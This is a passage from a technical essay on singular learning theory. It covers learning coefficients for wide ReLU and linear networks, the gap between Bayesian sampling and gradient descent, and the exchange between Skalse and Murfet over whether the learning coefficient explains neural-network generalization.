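The average error now falls like √(log n/n) instead of log n/n. If K_s falls like s^(−γ), the rate is (log n/n)^(γ/(γ+1)), which approaches the realizable rate when γ is large. The learner's own width doesn't appear in the leading terms if the network is wide enough to contain the best approximation. The user doesn't have to choose s, because the Bayesian average includes approximations of every size. Some protection against excess width therefore remains without realizability, but the constants still depend on the width, and they matter more when the best s keeps changing.

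Watanabe describes a similar process in which the posterior can move abruptly from one singularity to another as data is added, so the functions the learner effectively uses change with the sample size n. Units that are redundant at ten thousand samples may be needed at a million. The theorems for a fixed true function apply only after the last such move.

This picture works best when there is a clear gap between the true function's large and small features. Vaintrob gives a linear example without a gap. A network with one narrow hidden layer has to learn a matrix whose i-th singular value is i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. He says this roughly matches the bulk of the singular values in trained weight matrices. Neighbouring values are almost equal (at α = 0.4, the 100th and 101st differ by 0.4 per cent), so no cut-off separates a low-rank true map from a negligible remainder. With 1,000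 singular values and α = 0.4, the largest 85 or so account for half the sum of squares, and the largest 670 or so account for 90 per cent.

Vaintrob says that treating the small singular values as zero gets even the power of n in the free energy wrong. His post omits the derivation, so readers can't check this claim in detail. The slow decay does show that a low-rank approximation of such a matrix would be poor, so the trade-off above would give a correspondingly weak bound.

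### Where training ends

There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to end in the region where the local learning coefficient is smallest, although that region dominates the posterior as the sample size n goes to infinity.

We can estimate the difference in the example with 995 redundant ReLU units and inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose training starts from standard normal weights and eventually sets the output weights of the redundant units to zero without moving their boundaries. About three eighths of these units start dead and stay dead. Another three eighths are active on the whole interval. Their combined output is a straight line, so together they add only about ½ to the local coefficient. The remaining quarter have boundaries inside the interval, and each of them adds ½. The local coefficient is then about 130, compared with 5.5 where all the redundant units are dead.

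A Bayesian learner restricted to the neighbourhood of this solution would have a leading error of 130/n, but a trained network may not end up at exactly this solution.

Critics of singular learning theory disagree about how much this matters. Skalse doesn't share the objection because he considers gradient descent empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* replied that the difference is much more important than many people realize, citing networks trained on modular addition that sometimes memorize the examples even though they can generalize. Skalse answered that a Bayesian sampler would also find memorizing solutions occasionally, and asked whether training finds them more often than the posterior predicts. Comparing the two frequencies would test this directly, but neither person gave figures.

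Even a perfect sampler would leave a gap between theory and practice, since people usually deploy one network rather than an average over the posterior. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, gave the relevant formula in the same discussion. If we draw one parameter from the posterior, its expected loss is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the lowest loss the network can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. In a regular, realizable model ν is also d/2, so a single draw has twice the leading error of the Bayesian average. The bounds on λ for wide and deep networks leave ν unbounded. A small λ therefore doesn't guarantee a small error for a single sampled network, and the formula still assumes that training behaves like sampling.

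### A bounded coefficient can still be large

A wide linear network performs only as well as ordinary regression. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, 50,000 samples give a leading error of 15,360/50,000 ≈ 0.31 nats.

The ReLU bound is small only when the true network is small. A true network with a million parameters gives a bound of 500,000. If the labels are random, the smallest network that reproduces them usually needs more parameters as the number of labels grows, so the bound on the error doesn't fall with more labels. It shouldn't fall, because nobody can predict random labels. The theorem therefore explains good generalization only for tasks that a small network can perform, and it doesn't identify those tasks.

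Murfet separated the two issues in his exchange with Skalse. The first is how an overparameterized model can generalize well at all, when classical penalties such as the Bayesian information criterion seem to rule it out. He thought singular learning theory came close to answering this, subject to open questions about the large-sample limit and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real datasets. He considered the known values and bounds for tanh, ReLU and deep linear networks "far from resolving" this question. He also agreed that some popular introductions to the theory could give readers the impression that it had been resolved.

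Skalse argued that the second question can't be settled using λ, even in principle, because a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes a polynomial of degree four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claimed that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient among the natural solutions for one data point, although simpler functions also fit the point.

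By our calculation, the example doesn't work as stated. If the data determine the whole polynomial, each of its five coefficients adds ½ to λ, whether or not its true value is zero. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the interior of the parameter region. Only the multiplicity differs, and it favours the constant function 1, with θ = 11, over x⁴, with θ = 7. If the data consist of a single point, the local learning coefficient is ½ at every solution.

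A simpler model does illustrate Skalse's point. Let f(x) = (1 + b³)x⁴ with one parameter b. At b = 0 the function is x⁴ and the error grows as b⁶, so λ = 1/6. At b = −1 the function is zero and λ = ½. Murfet accepted that such models exist. He described the local coefficient as the difficulty of refining a nearly correct parameter in a particular model, which differs from the complexity of the function itself.

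Skalse's preferred explanation is that random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that training roughly samples from the weights that fit the data. He concluded that singular learning theory ignores the prior and the map from parameters to functions. Foré objected that λ depends on both. But for a fixed network, the shape of the prior normally affects only the constant term. In the ReLU network that learns the zero function, λ is zero, so the learner's entire summed error depends on the probability that random weights produce a function close to zero.
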